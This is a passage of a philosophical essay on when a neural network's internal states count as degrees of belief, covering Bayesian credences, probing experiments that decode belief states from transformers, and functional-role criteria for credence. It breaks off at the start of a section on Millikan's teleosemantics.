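# When a neural network's internal state counts as a degree of belief: functional-role, teleosemantic and interpretationist criteria

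## Credences, decoded probabilities and the question of ascription

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition. Philosophers usually write it as a number from 0 (certainty that the proposition is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). A person who thinks rain tomorrow is slightly more likely than not might have a credence of 0.55 in rain. Bayesian epistemology, surveyed in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry of that name, studies how credences should fit together and how they should change with new evidence.

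Artificial neural networks also produce probabilities. A language model outputs one for every word or word fragment that might come next, and researchers can often decode others from the numbers inside it, about matters the model never mentions. Calling one of these probabilities the network's own credence is an ascription, a claim that a system has a particular credence. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, observe that researchers routinely make such ascriptions, often because they want models to be honest about how sure they are. A model that merely imitated a careful speaker could give probabilities that match how often the events occur without reporting any confidence of its own. Whether a network has any confidence to report depends partly on what happens inside it and partly on what makes any state a belief.

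### Credences and how they change

The probability axioms set the standard for a coherent set of credences. No credence is below 0. A logical truth gets 1. And if two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other holds is the sum of the credences in each, from which it follows that credence in rain and credence in no rain add up to 1. For changes over time the standard is Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis H once evidence E is in:

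P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior, the probability of H before the evidence, and P(H | E) is the posterior, its probability given the evidence. Bayes' rule calculates the posterior by multiplying the prior by the probability of the evidence given H, then dividing by the overall probability of the evidence.

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability theory and epistemology* describes the probability axioms as standards for an ideally rational person, and real people fall short of them. So a person whose probabilities violate the axioms may still have credences. Numbers can also satisfy the axioms without being credences, as the market shares of three breweries do if no other brewery is in the market.

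On the mentalist reading of credence, a credence is a psychologically real state that, together with a person's desires, causes her to act as she does. On the behaviourist reading, it is a construct that a theorist derives from her choices. The statistician Leonard Savage proved that if a person's preferences among acts meet certain conditions, including transitivity, a theorist can represent her as maximising expected utility with exactly one credence function. An older version of the behaviourist reading, due to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, uses betting rates. If she will pay up to 73 pence for a ticket worth £1 if A is true, her credence in A is 0.73.

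Betting rates are an imperfect guide to degrees of belief, even in people. Eriksson and Rabinowicz (2013), in *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*, point out that making a bet can change the probability of the outcome. Someone who bets a month's salary that she will fall asleep by midnight may lie awake because of the bet, and the price she is willing to pay for it will reflect that risk. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* considers an intermediate position, on which dispositions to choose are only part of what it is to have a degree of belief.

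Keeling and Street argue that researchers who ascribe credences to language models mean credences in the mentalist sense. These researchers cite what the model reports and how often it repeats an answer, whereas a behaviourist would look for consistent choices. They also hope to learn about the model's processing, and a construct that plays no causal part in that processing could not help them do so. Keeling and Street conclude that language models plausibly have credences in this sense, but that the evidence does not settle the question.

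### From tokens to probabilities

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the network maps each token to a vector, a list of numbers. Each position in the text then has a running vector, called the residual stream. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) describes how each layer in turn reads from the stream and adds its result back in. Attention layers bring in weighted mixtures of information from earlier positions, while the feed-forward layers between them transform each position separately. After the last layer, a final set of weighted sums gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The softmax function exponentiates these scores and divides each result by the total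 of the results to produce the output probabilities, which are positive and sum to 1.

The network's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input, and they last only as long as that processing. The weights determine how activations at one stage lead to activations at the next, and they stay the same from one input to another.

In pre-training, a network assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens at each position in a very large body of text. The loss at each position is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the network's weights in small steps to lower that loss. The average loss is lowest when the output probabilities equal the true ones, so a network cannot reach the minimum just by ranking the most likely token first. Fine-tuning is further training on narrower material.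 For a chatbot, as Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, this usually means training on example conversations, followed by adjustment towards answers that human raters prefer.

A probe is a separate, much smaller model that researchers fit to a neural network's activations. They run the network on many inputs, record the activations, and label each recording with the value of the quantity they are looking for. A linear probe predicts that quantity from a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. If it predicts well on inputs not used to fit it, the quantity is linearly decodable. The usual score is R², the share of the quantity's variation that the probe accounts for, where 1 is perfect. The weighted sum is part of the probe, and the network itself need not compute it.

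### One observed symbol, three probabilities

Suppose a source is always in one of two hidden states, A or B, each with a prior probability of 0.5. At every step it emits 1 or 0. It emits 1 with probability 0.8 in state A and 0.3 in state B. It then stays in the same state with probability 0.9 and otherwise switches. An observer who knows all this sees a single 1.

| Proposition | Calculation | Probability |
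|---|---|---|
| The state that emitted the 1 was A | (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) | 0.73 |
| The next state is A | 0.9 × 0.727 + 0.1 × 0.273 | 0.68 |
| The next symbol is 1 | 0.8 × 0.682 + 0.3 × 0.318 | 0.64 |

Suppose a transformer has trained on many sequences from this source and predicts them about as well as possible. After one 1, its output probability for another will be close to 0.64. The transformer might believe to degree 0.64 that another 1 is coming, to degree 0.68 that the source is now in state A, and to degree 0.73 that it was in A a moment ago, or it might have none of these credences.

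A probe cannot distinguish among them because each is a linear function of the others. The probability that the next state is A is 0.1 plus 0.8 times the probability that the last state was A, and the probability of a 1 is 0.3 plus half the probability that the next state is A. Any weighted sum of activations that yields one of these numbers will therefore yield the others, with exactly the same R², after a change of scale and constant. The same is true of the probability of B and the fair price in pence of a ticket on A.

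The problem is worse at the last layer. For the network to output a probability of 0.64, its two logits must differ by the natural logarithm of 0.64/0.36, about 0.58, and this difference is a weighted sum of the activations feeding the output. The probability of a 1 from this source always lies between 0.35 and 0.75, a range in which the log odds are nearly linear in the probability. A linear probe on these activations should therefore recover all three probabilities from any network that predicts well, however it arrives at its predictions.

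Decoding after one symbol also shows little, because only two inputs are possible and any activation that differs between them can serve as a code for 0.73 in one case and 0.22 in the other. Longer sequences are a harder test because order matters. The probability that the next state is A is 0.40 after a 1 and then a 0, but 0.51 after a 0 and then a 1. A count of 1s cannot reproduce that difference, and a probe that gets hundreds of such cases right with one set of weights decodes more than a lookup table for single symbols.

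### The belief-state experiments

The experiment that much of the later work builds on did this with a richer source. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, which are sources of the same general kind as the one above: hidden states, fixed probabilities of moving between them, and visible symbols. They call the posterior over hidden states, given the symbols so far, a belief state. The term comes from the mathematics of prediction and does not imply that anything is believed. Its update rule is

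η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**)

Here η is the row of probabilities over hidden states before symbol x arrives. Each entry of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability of emitting x and moving to a particular state, given the current state. The denominator, in which **1** is a column of ones, rescales the result to sum to 1. Because the matrix includes the transition between states, the belief state in the two-state example is 0.68, not 0.73.

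Their main source was a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and a matching symbol for each. At each step, it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the symbol matching the resulting state with probability 0.85 and each of the other two symbols with probability 0.075. An observer starts by assigning each state a probability of one third. In a worked example from the blog post *towards understanding the representation of belief state*, three identical symbols in a row raise the probability of the matching state to 0.99, and one different symbol then lowers it to 0.57.

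Three probabilities that sum to 1 can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. The belief states for all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller copies of itself, because the same few updates apply repeatedly. The experimenters tested whether this intricate pattern would appear in their transformer, which had four layers and a residual stream of 64 numbers. They recorded the final-layer activations for every input sequence at every position, paired each with the correct belief state, and fitted a linear regression from the 64 numbers to the three probabilities. The activations, projected onto the triangle by this regression, reproduced the fractal.

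A regression on 64 numbers might produce many shapes, so the controls matter. The pattern was missing early in training and sharpened gradually. It still appeared when the experimenters fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the other 80%. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, which kept the target shape but broke its link to the sequences, the regression mapped every point to the middle of the triangle. These results make it hard to dismiss the fractal as an artefact of fitting.

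They do not show that the activations are about hidden states, because in Mess3, as in the two-state source, belief states and next-symbol probabilities carry the same information. *towards understanding the representation of belief state* derives the invertible linear map between them. A network that represented only accurate next-symbol probabilities would therefore also pass the test.

A different source, the Random-Random-XOR process, provided a more telling test. It repeatedly emits two random bits followed by a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. An observer who joins midway has to work out where in the cycle the source is. There are 36 possible belief states, and many of them give the same prediction for the next bit but different predictions for later ones. Shai and colleagues compared the distances between the network's representations of belief states with the distances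 between the true belief states and found an R² of 0.95. The R² was only 0.31 when they used distances between next-symbol predictions instead. The network distinguished situations even when it did not need to do so to predict the next symbol. This makes sense given its training, because those distinctions may matter for predicting a symbol several steps later.

However, the geometry did not appear in any one layer. The regression recovered it only from the concatenated activations of all layers, a vector that no part of the network takes as a single input. The experimenters say they did not test whether the network carries out Bayesian updating. They also mention a hand-built transformer that solves the same task without representing the belief states linearly. Linear decodability is therefore a discovery about what training tends to produce, but good prediction does not guarantee it.

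Piotrowski and colleagues later found that attention in a one-layer transformer adds up a separate correction for each earlier symbol, shrinking with distance, instead of updating step by step as the formula does. This produces a different fractal, which the feed-forward layer then turns into something close to the right one. The network may never match it exactly. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, trained 16 transformers on Mess3 for ten times as long as the original run and saw the probe's error fall smoothly. But in a single run of 100 million steps, the error eventually rose again and seemed to level off, which suggests that the activations were settling near the exact posterior rather than converging to it.

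Two other studies used more complicated sources. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five hidden processes at once and merged their outputs into single symbols. Tracking every joint combination of hidden states would have taken 242 dimensions. The trained network used about 10, with a separate subspace for each process, which looks a little more like having separate opinions on separate matters. But each process's belief state still corresponds one-to-one with the prediction for its own part of the next symbol, so the ambiguity of Mess3 remains.

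Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, moved from toy symbols to prose. A language model wrote ordinary-looking text while the experimenter nudged its activations in one of eight directions, and the active direction moved around a ring from neighbour to neighbour. A small transformer trained only on the text carried the posterior over the eight directions with an R² of 0.49, well short of the toy results. A control network, trained on text in which the direction jumped at random and so had no ring to learn, scored 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the score therefore reflects recognition of the current direction from recent words. Only the remaining 0.08 or so suggests that the network had learned how the hidden variable moves, which distinguishes this posterior from a cruder one.

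### Content, attitude and degree

Keeling and Street draw a distinction that helps clarify what such results leave open. A network's activations may contain information about whether a proposition is true without the network taking a belief-like attitude to it, and the network may take such an attitude without that attitude having a number that works as a degree of confidence.

Content is what a state is about, or the condition under which it is correct. In the two-state example, the candidates include the last hidden state, the next one and the next symbol. Shai and colleagues note that infinitely many hidden Markov models generate any given stream of data. For example, one could split state A into two states that behave identically, and no sequence would reveal the split. They propose that networks should represent the states of the smallest model that suffices. This is reasonable as a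 prediction about geometry, but it does not by itself explain why an activation would be about those states rather than, say, the recent symbols. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that a one-layer transformer trained on a three-state source behaved almost exactly like a weighted tally of the last several observations.

Whether an activation is in error depends on what it represents. Suppose that after some long sequence the true posterior is 0.68 and the best probe reads 0.66. The activation is slightly inaccurate if it represents the hidden state, but may be exactly accurate if it represents a weighted tally of recent symbols. The levelling-off that Farrugia-Roberts observed fits either description, and improving the probe further would not decide between them. Millière and Buckner argue more generally that a state that cannot be incorrect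 is merely an effect of its causes, and that saying when a state is incorrect requires a theory of what it is supposed to track.

Attitude is the way in which a system holds a content. The same proposition can be believed, hoped for, supposed for the sake of argument or attributed to somebody else. Keeling and Street point out that if the strength of a model's desires happened to correlate with the truth, a probe could read truth off states that were still desires. With language models, a more likely error is to mistake other people's opinions for the model's own. A model continuing a speech by a character who thinks the earth is flat needs some state that tracks what the character would say, and researchers may take a probe's reading of that state to be the model's view. They could check how the rest of the network uses the state, but decoding alone doesn't show this, since Dai and colleagues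 found information in the early layers of pre-trained models that later computation bypassed.

A decoded number that looks like a probability may not be a degree of belief, because a probability can be part of what is believed. Someone certain that a coin has a 0.64 chance of landing heads has a credence of 1 in that proposition. A network might likewise have a state with 0.64 in its content without being 64% confident of anything. The number might also measure how much evidence has come in, or how often a phrase appeared in training. To be a credence, it has to rise with evidence for the proposition and fall with evidence against it, and the credences in the proposition and its denial must not add up to more than 1. It is an empirical question whether the numbers that researchers obtain by asking a model, sampling its answers or reading its output probabilities behave this way.

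Four accounts of belief offer criteria for ascribing credences. Functional-role accounts identify a credence by its typical causes and effects. On these accounts, the 0.68 would count as a credence if evidence moved it, and if inference and action drew on it, in the ways characteristic of confidence. Teleosemantics, which Ruth Millikan and Nicholas Shea have developed in different forms, makes content depend on what selection, learning or design shaped a state or mechanism to do. On Daniel Dennett's intentional-stance account, a system has beliefs if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Radical interpretation ascribes credences, desires and meanings together, in whichever combination makes the best sense of all the evidence about the system.

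## Functional-role accounts: what a credence must do

Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by its role, meaning its typical causes and effects within the system that has it. On this view, pain is whatever state is typically caused by injury and typically causes wincing, complaint and a wish for the pain to stop. A functionalist about credences therefore cares less about the number a probe returns than about what changes the underlying activations and what those activations affect.

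### Defining a state by what it does

In his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", Frank Ramsey treated the strength of a belief as the extent to which a person is prepared to act on it. His example is a traveller at a crossroads who thinks one road is probably right and sees somebody across the fields who could tell him. How far he will walk to ask depends on how sure he is and how much the answer matters. Suppose the right road is worth 10 units more to him than the wrong one, and his credence that he has picked it is 0.68. If he sets off without asking, he has a 0.32 chance of losing 10 units, so asking is worthwhile as long as the detour loses him no more than 3.2 units. At a credence of 0.90, the limit falls to 1 unit. In his 1929 note "Probability and Partial Belief", Ramsey replaced this psychological reading with one that treats subjective probability as a consistency condition on the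 theory that people maximise expected utility. The earlier reading is more useful to functionalists because it treats a credence as a state with effects.

The traveller's behaviour depends on what he wants as well as on what he believes, which makes it hard to define belief or desire alone. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) cites Robert Stalnaker, who defines each in terms of the other. On his account, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it and one's other beliefs were true. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true.

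David Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, showed how to define both at once. He imagines a detective who tells the company in a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body: Y set a time bomb in the attic, X met Z in the billiard room, and so on. Nobody has heard these names before, yet everybody understands them, because the story reserves each name for whoever did the things it describes. In the same way, if T[t] is a theory that introduces a list of new terms t, Lewis puts variables in place of the terms and defines

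t = the one and only x such that T[x]

The right-hand side contains none of the new terms, so the definition is not circular. For mental states, T consists of platitudes about how people in various combinations of mental states tend to respond to stimuli and which further mental states they tend to enter. Lewis includes only platitudes that are common knowledge, and he requires most, but not all, of them to be true. Belief is whatever state occupies the role of belief. This would be some neural state in people and a pattern of activations, or some part of one, in a transformer.

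Because the platitudes come from common sense, philosophers call this common-sense functionalism. Psychofunctionalists take the defining theory from scientific psychology instead. William Lycan comes close to their view, since he thinks the word "belief" points dimly at a natural kind that only a mature psychology will reveal. *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (Ramsey, Stich and Garon, 1990) quotes the passage (this is William Ramsey, not the much earlier Frank).

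The choice matters for a system unlike a human. Lewis allows that different states may occupy the same role in different organisms, so a network could have credences if its activations were related in roughly the right ways to its input, its output and one another, provided "stimuli" and "responses" are read broadly enough to cover tokens. For a psychofunctionalist, the answer depends on what science finds. If human confidence turns out to depend on a particular kind of memory, and the definition of credence includes that finding, a network without such a memory has no credences, however well it reasons. If science finds a broader kind of state, the network might have credences after all. Lycan himself expects belief to be an information-bearing state of a sentient being, which would exclude any network that feels nothing. Keeling and Street separate credence from consciousness, since one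 can hold that credences are computational states, which brains and computers realise differently, without holding the same about conscious experience.

### Evidence, combination and guidance

Most common-sense platitudes about confidence concern what changes it, how one degree of confidence bears on another, and what people do because of it. Each platitude gives a condition that a state must meet to have the role of a credence.

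The evidence condition requires a credence to rise with evidence for its proposition and fall with evidence against it. In the two-state example, another 1 should raise the credence from 0.68 to 0.78, and a 0 should lower it to 0.40.

Under the combination condition, credences must produce further credences. The 0.68 combines with the chances of a 1 in each state to give a credence of 0.64 that the next symbol is a 1. Combined also with the chances of switching states, it gives 0.44 for two more 1s in a row. An internal state that contributed to the first forecast but never the second would play only part of the role.

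The guidance condition requires a credence to affect output jointly with goals. The trained transformer meets this condition less well. It turns 0.68 into a forecast in one fixed way, because training gave it one objective. Frank Ramsey's traveller, by contrast, behaves differently when the stakes change, even though his credence stays the same. One could build a network with more of this flexibility. Suppose a marker at the start of each sequence indicates whether the network will score points for naming the more likely next symbol or the less likely one. If the same internal 0.68 led it to choose 1 under the first marker and 0 under the second, that state would function much more like a credence.

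A state can also be perfectly decodable yet have no effect on the rest of the network. Suppose an added circuit writes one extra number into the transformer's residual stream, setting it to the posterior for A after every symbol, and no later layer reads it. A probe recovers the number with an R² of 1, and evidence changes it exactly as Bayes' rule prescribes. But if an experimenter sets it to 0.2, no other activation changes. If later layers did use the number, changing it from 0.68 to 0.2 should lower the output probability of a 1 from 0.64 to 0.40.

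Baker, Lange and colleagues (*Use and usability*, 2026) distinguish four things that people often conflate: whether a state carries information, whether the information is relevant to the system's goals, whether its format suits later processing, and whether later processing uses it. The spare number meets the first three conditions but not the fourth. Baker and colleagues don't insist on one answer about whether to call such a state a representation, since computer scientists and philosophers use that word for different purposes. A functionalist about credences cannot count it as a credence, because a credence's role consists partly of its effects and this state has none.

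A state can count as a credence even if it has no effect on a particular occasion. Ramsey and colleagues describe Alice, who wants to send some e-mail from her office and also wants to talk to her research assistant there. She may have gone in that day only because she wanted to talk to the assistant, but she still wanted to send the e-mail, and that desire alone might have been enough to make her go. The spare number is disqualified because it would make no difference on any input.

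Even if the network uses a number, that use may not settle what the number represents, for the same reason that a probe doesn't. If a later layer calculates the chance of a 1 from the probability that the next state is A, we can equally well describe it as calculating that chance from the probability that the last state was A. Both descriptions fit the same weights and effects. The three conditions are better at showing whether a network holds a state in the way one holds a belief than which of several interchangeable propositions the state is about.

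### Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria

Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose more detailed criteria for language models. They doubt that the usual behavioural methods will work, since a model cannot collect winnings from a bet and may have no preference for money. But researchers can read and change all of a model's activations. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal state that marks sentences as true or false, or as more or less probable, and that the model uses to produce its output. Such a state is belief-like to the extent that it meets their criteria of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

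Accuracy means that the decoded beliefs are mostly true on questions the model would be expected to know the answer to. For credences, the measure is a strictly proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster does best on average by reporting exactly the probability she holds. One version of the Brier score gives a reported probability x a score of 1 − (1 − x)² if the proposition is true and 1 − x² if it is false. If the probability is really 0.68, reporting 0.68 scores 0.78 on average and reporting 0.90 scores 0.73. Accuracy is required because ascribing beliefs to a model is worthwhile partly because true beliefs would explain its success. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead, since a model trained on falsehoods might reasonably believe them, but they judged reasonableness too hard to test.

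A probe's accuracy is not enough to show that it has found belief, because the test questions need settled answers. On such questions, true statements also tend to be easy to check online, accepted by scientists and believed by most Westerners, and the probe may have found any of these properties.

Coherence means that the decoded credences roughly obey the probability axioms, stay the same when a sentence is reworded, and extend to combinations of sentences. A method that works for "Paris is in France" and for "Proust was a French author" should also work for the two joined by "and". Without coherence, it would be unclear what the model's view was. Coherence can be tested without knowing the answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but it is certainly even or odd. But coherence is too weak a test of belief on its own, because the sentences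 true in some other possible world are also consistent with one another, and a model could keep track of them without believing any.

Uniformity means that one way of decoding works across subjects, so a probe fitted to sentences about cities also reads the model's beliefs about numbers or plants. Researchers can then find out what a model believes about questions nobody can answer, which are the cases they most want to know about. Herrmann and Levinstein mention some weak evidence that current models lack uniformity. Uniformity alone does little to show that a state is a belief, since a model might also encode sentence length the same way across subjects.

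Use means that the model tends to draw on the state, in a way appropriate to belief, when it determines its output. This criterion rules out a copy of information that has no effect on output, but many states that are not beliefs affect output too. If an experimenter changes a model's internal marking of the word "people" from plural to singular, the model should predict "is" next instead of "are". The right effect is clear in this grammatical case, but for a belief it depends on what else is going on in the model, since more accurate beliefs would improve both an honest model's answers and a deceptive model's lies. If a model performs worse when experimenters reverse a supposed truth signal, that is evidence of use, but nobody yet understands the whole algorithm well enough to say what every effect of a belief should be.

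A state can meet each of the four criteria to a greater or lesser degree. People's beliefs are not perfectly coherent either, and Herrmann and Levinstein see no threshold at which a state becomes a belief. They intend the criteria to establish both how far a state works as a belief inside the model and how useful it is to the people studying the model, so a state that worked as a belief but that nobody could read would not meet their standard.

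The uniformity requirement is sensible for a research programme but awkward as part of a theory of what credences are. What counts as uniform depends on the available decoding methods, so a better probe could bring a network closer to having a belief-like representation without any change in the network itself. Herrmann and Levinstein partly accept this. They say that a model that tracked truth in a piecemeal way would have beliefs in some sense but no single belief-like representation. A functionalist can agree and treat uniformity as a condition on finding credences, and accuracy, coherence and use as closer to conditions on having them.

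Whether the small transformer's 0.68 counts as a credence depends heavily on the test. Accuracy is easy to measure because the experimenter knows the hidden states. Coherence can be an artifact of the probe-fitting method. If the experimenter fits probes for A and for B by ordinary least squares, with a constant, on targets that add up to 1, the two readings will add up to 1 on every input, whatever the network is like. Uniformity hardly applies to a network that deals with one subject. The most important criteria are therefore use and responsiveness to evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein leave out the second, imposing no condition on how beliefs change over time, partly because philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires any. Yet responsiveness is central to the role of a credence, and it is the criterion that the belief-state experiments come closest to testing.

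Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria overlap with three that Harding proposed in *Operationalizing representation in natural language processing* (2023) for linguistic properties such as grammatical number. A pattern of activations represents such a property if it carries information about the property, if the model uses that information to perform its task, and if the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. Herrmann and Levinstein match Harding's information requirement with their accuracy requirement, and Harding's use requirement with their own. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) follows Harding in holding that a successful probe shows that the activations carry information about the property, just as smoke carries information about fire.

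They drop misrepresentation as redundant, because a state that marks sentences as true or false can always mark one wrongly. *Representation in large language models* (2025) also leaves it out. Harding includes it because representation should explain success and misrepresentation should explain failure. If the two-state network's activations encoded 0.40 after two 1s, where the correct value is 0.78, and it therefore gave the next 1 a probability of 0.50 instead of 0.69, the misrepresentation would explain the poor forecast. That explanation is available whether or not the possibility of error is a separate criterion. *Representation in large language models* raises a more substantial objection, that Harding ties representation to a particular task, so a finding about one task is little evidence about the next. This is a serious limitation for credences, since people carry the same confidence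 from one task to another.

### Inferring credences from abilities

These criteria help identify a credence if there is one, but Keeling and Street ask whether there is any reason to think that language models have credences at all. They set aside what models say about their own confidence, which may be mere imitation, and find an inference to the best explanation more promising. A language model can find its way around a simulated environment with commands such as "move left" and then describe the layout from the textual feedback. If internal degrees of confidence about the layout best explain this ability, that is a reason to think the model has them. Keeling and Street compare this reasoning to the argument that the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if the unobservable things they describe did not exist.

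They find the argument too quick, because the model may have picked up statistical patterns in language that are good enough for the task. For a functionalist, the force of this objection depends on how the patterns work inside the model. If they include a state that feedback updates, that combines with similar states and that guides the next move, then the model has credences and the patterns implement them. The patterns are a rival explanation only if they work in another way, such as through a mass of associations between phrases that never brings the evidence about the layout together. Herrmann and Levinstein reply similarly to the complaint that language models merely predict sequences. They argue that sequence prediction is what training rewarded, just as evolution rewarded reproduction, and humans still came to track the truth in some areas as a by-product.

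Probes that recover truth from activations add some support, but Keeling and Street raise two doubts about them. One is that the state might be a desire whose strength happens to follow the truth. A belief that the source is in state A encourages acts that would succeed if the source were in A, whereas a desire for it to be in A encourages acts that would put it there. A network that only predicts cannot affect its source, so we can never tell the two apart from its behaviour. The difference matters a great deal in a system that can act. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts a system that believes a war has broken out with one that has war as its goal.

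The other doubt is that a state might track truth in a belief-like way without being graded. A network could mark each sentence simply as true or false, and a probe might still return intermediate values because the activations are noisy. Graded effects on the network's output would show that the degrees are real. If an intervention raises the small transformer's 0.68 to 0.90, its probability for a 1 should rise from 0.64 to 0.75. With an all-or-nothing mark, small changes would have no effect until one crossed a threshold. The doubt has less force for the small transformer, which has to produce graded forecasts to do well, than for a language model's representation of whether Paris is in France.

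### Separate beliefs in a distributed network

Ramsey and colleagues raise the more basic difficulty that a neural network may contain nothing separate enough to be a belief. They argue that common sense treats beliefs as distinct states with contents, each of which may or may not have an effect on a given occasion. They call this propositional modularity. For example, Henry can forget that his car keys are in the refrigerator without forgetting anything else. Inspector Clouseau, who knows that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train is out of service, may infer that the butler is lying from either fact or from both, and on this view there is a correct answer as to which he used.

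To show that a network need not work like this, they trained one with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit to judge 16 propositions, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false). It gave outputs above 0.9 for every truth and below 0.1 for every falsehood, and it correctly accepted "Cats have legs", which was not in its training set. They then trained a second network on the same propositions plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many weights throughout, and no part of the second corresponded to the added fact. They concluded that in a network of this kind, it makes no sense to ask whether the belief that dogs have fur played a part in a particular judgement. They argued that if human memory works like this, there are no beliefs. By the same reasoning, artificial networks would have no beliefs, and presumably no credences either.

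Ramsey and colleagues admitted that finding a hidden but separate encoding would seriously undermine their argument. Directions in activation space are the obvious candidates for such an encoding. A direction is a fixed pattern across many activations, like the weighted sum in a linear probe, and an experimenter can shift the activations along one direction without changing the others. Each unit may contribute to many directions, so inspecting units or weights one at a time would miss them. The transformer that Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues trained on five hidden processes represented each posterior in its own subspace. If changing one of these posteriors altered only the predictions that depend on it, the posteriors would be separate in the sense that Ramsey and colleagues' argument requires.

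In 1990 the critics had suggested that beliefs might be patterns of activation. Ramsey and colleagues replied that beliefs last for years, whereas a pattern vanishes with its input, and that a network has only one pattern at a time. Neither reply is a strong objection to credences about the current input. Chalmers distinguishes occurrent attitudes, which are active now, from dispositional ones. A network would encode the first in its activations and the second in its weights. Confidence that the source is now in state A is occurrent, so it need not outlast the sequence. A transformer also has more than one pattern at a time, since it keeps a separate vector for every position in the text. If a prompt states both of Clouseau's premises, an experimenter could reverse the truth signal at one of them and see whether the conclusion about the butler changed. This would give a clear meaning to the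 question of which belief led to the conclusion.

A truth direction that serves every sentence fits Lewis's treatment of belief better than an account that requires a separate state for each proposition. To avoid having as many kinds of mental state as there are propositions, Lewis proposed a single state of belief that relates people to propositions, as temperature relates objects to numbers. In a network, the direction would supply the degree of belief, and the rest of the vector at that position would supply the proposition.

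Stored knowledge is a harder case, because a language model's belief that Paris is the capital of France, if it has one, persists in the weights while the model is processing something else. The critics next suggested that such beliefs are dispositions to produce certain activations, and Ramsey and colleagues replied that these dispositions are inseparable from one another in a distributed network. Directions in activation space do not rebut that reply. To rebut it, researchers would have to find changes to the weights that remove one fact and leave the others intact, as when Henry lost a single belief.

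### How closely the role must match

A state will rarely fit the human role perfectly, so a functionalist has to decide how much of the role it must fill. This is the problem of grain. Lewis's detective might wrongly place Y in the attic at 11:17 instead of 11:37, and the names would still refer to the culprits because the story is nearly true of them. Lewis calls this near-realisation and says that it is hard to analyse but easy to understand. It is easy to understand when one time is wrong, but much less so when the system has no body, no lasting memory and one fixed objective. Ramsey and colleagues face the same difficulty when they ask whether a theory's errors mean that the things it describes don't exist. Copernicus showed that earlier astronomers were wrong about the planets, whereas Lavoisier showed that there was no phlogiston. Ramsey and colleagues know of no general rule that separates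 the two kinds of case, and call the decision a judgement call.

Even a thermostat has something like beliefs if it is described coarsely enough. Chalmers says it plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims for 70. He counts such states as generalised propositional attitudes, a wider category he proposes partly to sidestep disputes about whether machines have minds. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss a more demanding case, language agents, which are programs that give a language model written files of memories and goals. The agents they describe live in a simulated town called Smallville. One agent, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, invited the other residents and asked what they would like to do there. The program passes the relevant sentences from these files to the language model, which uses them to make a plan, so the sentences play much of the role of beliefs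 and desires.

| State | Does evidence change it? | Does it combine with other such states? | Does it guide output along with goals that can vary? | Does confidence come in degrees? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thermostat's temperature reading | Yes | No | Yes, the setting can change | No |
| The small transformer's 0.68, if later layers use it | Yes | Yes | No, the objective is fixed | Yes |
| A sentence in a Smallville agent's memory | Yes, through new entries | Yes, when the model plans | Yes | No |

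The Smallville agents easily meet Ramsey and colleagues' demand for separate beliefs, since one can delete a single line from a file. But a line is either in the file or not, and it records a degree of confidence only if it mentions a probability. The small transformer has degrees of confidence but no goals. Which system is closer to having credences depends on which part of the human role one considers essential, and further measurement of either system will not settle that.

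Functionalists disagree about who should decide what role a state must play to count as a credence. Lewis leaves it to the community of speakers, whose shared platitudes fix the meaning of mental words. Psychofunctionalists leave it to scientists, once they know which features of human confidence belong together. Herrmann and Levinstein give part of the decision to the people who want to use the ascriptions, and Chalmers expects researchers to design new categories as they need them. Keeling and Street's reading of the research limits this freedom, because they argue that researchers who ascribe credences to language models mean the same kind of state that people have, not a similar one that might be called a "schmedence". For those who want honest models, the essential part of the role is the link between confidence and assertion. A speaker's credence is what an honest report of it would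 express and a dishonest one would hide. The small transformer makes no assertions, so its 0.68 could fully meet the evidence and combination conditions and still lack this link.

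## Millikan's teleosemantics: producers, consumers and proper functions

Functional-role accounts consider what a state does now, while the philosopher Ruth Millikan considers its history. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has the purpose of pumping blood, and a can opener too badly made to open cans still has the purpose of opening them. Millikan bases her theory of content on purposes of this kind. In her theory, what a state is about depends on the jobs of the mechanisms that produce and use it, and the state is wrong when the world is not as those jobs require it to be. She set out the theory in a book, *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), and a shorter paper, "Biosemantics" (1989).

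### How a mechanism gets a proper function

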